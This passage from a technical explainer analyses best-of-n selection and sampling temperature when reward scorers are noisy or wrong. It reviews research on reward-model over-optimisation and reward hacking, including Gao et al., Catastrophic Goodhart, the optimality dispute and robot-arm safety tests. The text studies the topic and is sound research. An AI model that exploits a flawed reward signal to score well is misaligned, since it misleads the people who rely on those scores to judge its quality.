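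The best temperature rose with the number of samples but changed little beyond 32 samples. Models fine-tuned for the task worked best at temperatures of about 0.9 to 1.1, and general-purpose models at about 0.5 to 0.7. Du and colleagues suggest that a specialised model can produce more varied outputs before their quality drops.

Their method, TURN, estimates the temperature at which samples start to deteriorate. It measures the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution (how uncertain the model is about the next token) at a series of temperatures. Entropy rises slowly with temperature at first, then sharply, which they explain as a cascade in which one bad token makes further bad tokens more likely. TURN picks the temperature at which the logarithm of the entropy starts to curve upwards. It adds 0.1 for best-of-n, which needs only one correct sample, while majority voting needs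 the right answer to be the most common.

The table shows the average loss in accuracy compared with the best temperature for each model, with 128 samples.

| Task | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 | T = 1.1 | TURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, majority voting | 8.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| MBPP, best-of-n | 22.5% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

TURN beats the best fixed temperature on each task, though by only about half a percentage point. In a test with one Llama model on MATH, 40 samples per temperature were enough to choose a good temperature. But the entropy curve does not depend on n, so TURN gives the same temperature for 4 samples as for 128. For small n, that temperature will often be too high.

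## What happens when the score is noisy or wrong?

When βΔ is 0.1, best-of-10 raises the probability of choosing the better of two actions from 52.5% to 99.94%, provided the scorer always ranks them correctly. If each score contains independent noise, extra samples can stop raising this probability while it is still well below 100%. If the scorer consistently overrates a bad action, extra samples eventually make choosing that action almost certain.

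### Fresh noise puts a ceiling on β_eff

Suppose the scorer adds an independent random error to the utility of each draw, even when two draws are the same action. The calculation is simplest if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/γ, so that a larger γ means a more accurate scorer. Draw i then wins with probability

exp(γU_i) / (the sum of exp(γU_j) over all n draws).

This follows from writing the Gumbel error as −(1/γ) log W_i, where W_i is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. The noisy score is then −(1/γ) log(W_i × exp(−γU_i)), so the candidate with the highest score is the one with the shortest rescaled waiting time, W_i × exp(−γU_i). Each rescaled time is exponential with rate exp(γU_i), and the probability that it is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

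Selection among the n draws is therefore a softmax at γ, which makes this procedure identical to soft best-of-n. As n grows, the share of each action among the draws approaches its base probability, and the result approaches a policy proportional to

exp(βU) × exp(γU) = exp((β + γ)U).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves this limit. Two inequalities in *ExpBoN* imply that the mean utility never exceeds its limiting value, so if we match on mean utility, no number of samples can raise β_eff above β + γ.

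With β = 1, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 10, the ceiling is 11 and the better action levels off at 75%.

| n | Exact scores: better action | β_eff | Noisy scores: better action | β_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1 | 52.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 77.4% | 12 | 64.0% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 29 | 70.1% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 99.94% | 74 | 73.2% | 10.1 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 744 | 74.9% | 10.9 |
| no limit | 100% | no limit | 75.0% | 11 |

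The noise in this example has a standard deviation of 0.13, slightly more than the gap between the actions. Extra draws give both actions more chances at a lucky score instead of averaging out the noise. Averaging several scores for each action would reduce the noise. Lowering the policy's temperature would avoid it, since that uses no scorer.

Exponentially distributed noise with rate γ has the same ceiling and reaches it faster. An action with utility U scores above the highest true utility, U\*, with probability exp(−γ(U\* − U)), which is the acceptance rate in Ortega and colleagues' rejection sampling. Because exponential noise is memoryless, all draws that score above U\* have the same chance of winning, whatever their utility. If at least one draw scores above U\*, the winner follows the softmax at β + γ exactly. In the two-action example, 99.2% of batches of four contain such a draw.

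### Heavy-tailed errors are the worst case

The ceiling depends on how quickly score errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the base policy and have utilities 1 and 0. As n grows, the winning score rises, so the choice between them depends increasingly on how often each action produces very high scores. The table gives the odds that a draw scoring above a threshold is the better action.

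| Threshold | Gaussian error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, rate 1 | Error above x with probability 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With Gaussian errors, the odds keep improving, so β_eff grows without limit, but slowly. For small gaps it is about β + m_n/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With exponential errors, the odds stay fixed, which produces the ceiling. With the heavy-tailed errors in the last column, the odds fall back towards 1 to 1. A very high score then nearly always comes from a very large error, so the action's utility hardly matters.

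Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They write the score as V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an independent error, and assume that V has a finite mean, that X is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and that very high values of V are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. Under these assumptions, the average utility of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have tails lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average utility grows without bound.

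Their theorem concerns a fixed threshold, but it carries over to best-of-n when scores are continuous. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is a draw from the base policy conditioned on scoring above it. This threshold keeps rising with n, so best-of-n with heavy-tailed errors eventually does no better on average than a single draw. The same is true if each output has a fixed error instead of a new one each time it is scored, as long as the errors are independent of utility and outputs never repeat.

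Kwa and colleagues also proved a stronger result about training with a KL penalty. If the score is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the score, these policies may be no more useful than the base policy. The result does not apply to best-of-n, because n determines its KL divergence when scores are continuous. A bounded score prevents the problem under a KL penalty, but mapping the scores into a bounded range with an increasing function does not change their order, so best-of-n still picks the same outputs.

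Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the catastrophe. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because reward models tend to make systematic mistakes.

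### Errors that the scorer repeats

For the softmax policy with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, suppose the scorer gives the first two actions their correct scores but always gives the worst action a 3. The exact best-of-n formula still applies, with the worst action now ranked first.

| n | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 |
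| 2 | 76.8% | 6.0% | 17.2% | 1.60 |
| 4 | 68.2% | 0.4% | 31.4% | 1.37 |
| 10 | 38.9% | almost 0% | 61.1% | 0.78 |
| 32 | 4.9% | almost 0% | 95.1% | 0.10 |

The second draw helps slightly, because it lowers the probability of the middle action by more than it raises that of the worst one. After that, more samples make the result worse, and best-of-n converges on the worst action. Cooling the same policy to β = 4 picks the best action 98% of the time, and further cooling converges on it, because cooling shifts probability toward the action the policy already makes most likely.

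The policy can also be wrong. In the 52-action example from the previous section, the policy gave a wrong action more probability than the right one, so lowering the temperature made the results worse, while best-of-n with a perfect scorer found the right action. The choice between more samples and a lower temperature therefore depends partly on whether the scorer or the policy is more reliable.

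### Over-optimised reward models

A rise followed by a fall in true quality is the usual sign of over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

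For best-of-n, the improvement in gold score followed the curve

R = d(A − Bd), where d = √KL

and A and B are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL. Since KL grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can take a very large number of samples. If the gold score peaks at n = 10, the curve predicts no net gain at n of about 740. If it peaks at n = 100, that point comes at about five million.

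Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did almost no better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection because it started from a higher score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and an independent error are both Gaussian, expected true quality rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the score, so simple noise cannot explain the decline. The fraction is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, so with equal variances half of the apparent improvement is real. They attribute the decline mainly to the proxy becoming less reliable on unusual outputs. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding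 length beyond the point where it helps.

Choi and colleagues derived a curve with the same two terms, √KL and KL, for a tilt by any imperfect score. The first coefficient depends on how strongly the score varies with human-rated quality, and the second on the skewness of their joint distribution. The derivation covers only gentle optimisation, and they tested it up to 0.10 nats of KL. Best-of-2 with continuous scores already reaches 0.19 nats, so their result does not explain a decline at several nats.

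For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. A second sample helps if μ_c is above μ_w. For large n the standard deviations decide the outcome, so if σ_w is larger, the success rate eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

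n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n\* is about 7 when right answers score 1 point higher on average, and about 3,000 when they score 2 points higher. Yano and colleagues propose estimating n\* without labelled answers. Their method fits two Gaussians to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling when more draws seem likely to hurt. It can fail if wrong answers score higher on average, because it then mislabels the two groups.

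Even when the failure rate approaches zero as n grows, it falls more slowly with an imperfect scorer. In the Gaussian case, it falls roughly as a power of n, whereas with a perfect scorer it falls exponentially.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled the scorer's errors directly. They drew up to 75 candidate movements for a simulated robot arm and scored each in a second simulator, introducing faults only into the second one. One fault added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, and two others made the arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands.

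On average across 60 tasks, 75 candidates still did better than one when the scorer was faulty, but the benefit was smaller than with an accurate scorer. The robot finished safely in 43.8% of episodes with a single candidate, 47.0% with 75 candidates and a faulty scorer, and 49.8% with 75 candidates and an accurate scorer. The share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% with a single candidate to 9.1% with a faulty scorer and 4.5% with an accurate one.

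On some tasks, the gains did reverse at larger n. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the effect, and the group had only 50 episodes at each n. Their evidence from individual decisions is stronger. With noisy object positions, they took saved sets of candidates, discarded any that the scorer predicted to be unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. The number of picks that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A safety filter that relies on the same faulty predictions cannot catch these picks.

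### The dispute over optimality

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyzes how much true reward best-of-n can lose when the scorer is flawed. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on outputs from the base policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as the base policy does, so the mean squared error on its selected outputs is at most nε². The average error is then at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.2 at n = 4 and 0.8 at n = 64.

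Compared with a good target policy, the total loss is at most about

C log(1/ε)/n + √n × ε,

up to constant factors, once n is large enough compared with C. Here C measures how much more likely the target policy makes its outputs than the base policy does. The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good output, while the second grows because they also include more of the scorer's mistakes. For any n, the paper constructs a case in which the loss really does reach about √n × ε.

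With the best choice of n, best-of-n has a loss of roughly (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best possible method has a loss of about √C × ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 0.10 and 0.03 when C = 10 and ε = 0.01. Best-of-n does worse because a single parameter, n, controls both the number of outputs considered and how heavily the method relies on the scorer.

The proposed remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims for a policy proportional to

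base probability × max(0, score − c),

where the cutoff c depends on a chosen level of caution. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas a tilt's weight rises exponentially. The method uses the samples to estimate c and then accepts or rejects outputs according to their weight. Its guarantee does not deteriorate as n grows.

The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over single draws from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics, using 8,192 samples. The margins of error are about one point.

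| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The remedy clearly helped with the weakest scorer but did not help with the two strongest. The comparison also slightly favours it, because the team tuned the remedy's level of caution but did not tune n for best-of-n.

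In March 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success differently. It judges a policy by its win rate against the base policy, and a scorer by how often it misjudges which of two ordinary outputs is better. The argument for the change is that people usually supply comparisons, not numerical rewards. Rescaling the scores also changes the squared error, but not which output best-of-n selects.

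Under these measures, a well-chosen n makes best-of-n optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result relies on rare outputs with extreme rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. The two analyses agree when answers are either right or wrong, because the average reward and the win rate then measure the same thing. In both analyses, too large an n leads to reward hacking.

Which verdict applies depends on how serious the mistakes can be. In a win rate, a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one count as the same loss. This may be reasonable for comparing chat responses, but it hides the danger when a rare bad output can do great harm.

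A simpler remedy, also from the March paper, is to pick at random from the top 1/M of the samples, with M fixed in advance. Increasing n then makes the cutoff more precise without making selection more extreme. In the three-action example with the overrated worst action, choosing from the top half (M = 2) gives a mean utility of 1.64 for large n, which is higher than ordinary best-of-n achieves at any n. But with M = 4 the mean drops to 1.28, so M still needs tuning.

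### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n is another way to limit the damage from a flawed score. It is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the scores, so its effective inverse temperature has the same ceiling, β + γ, when the score is the policy's own utility. When the score is wrong, this ceiling also limits how much selection can amplify the error.

Soft best-of-n works best when the scorer's mistakes are small. Suppose the scorer rates the worst of the three actions at 2.1, just above the best action's 2. Ordinary best-of-n converges on the worst action. Soft best-of-n with γ = 1 picks it only 11.6% of the time, even with unlimited samples, and the mean utility is 1.66. If the scorer rates the worst action at 3, soft best-of-n picks it 24.5% of the time and the mean utility falls to 1.42, below the 1.58 from a single draw.

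Aminian and colleagues derived upper bounds on the loss of true reward under ordinary and soft best-of-n. The bound is lower for ordinary best-of-n when the scorer is accurate, but it can be lower for soft best-of-n, at a suitable strength, when the scorer is inaccurate. Comparing upper bounds does not prove which method loses less, but the results of a small experiment were consistent with the comparison. They sampled answers from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model and used a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

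Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection with 75 candidate movements. The table gives the share of episodes that finished safely, with the strength they highlighted for each fault.

| Fault in the scorer | Hard selection | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The best strength differed between faults, and strengths were compared on the same episodes used for the reported results, which probably makes soft selection look better than it is. In the first two rows, soft selection with a faulty scorer beat hard selection with an accurate one, which finished safely 49.8% of the time. With 600 episodes per setting, differences this small could be due to chance. But the accurate scorer also looked only five control steps ahead, so the movement it ranked highest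 was not always the best one for the whole task.
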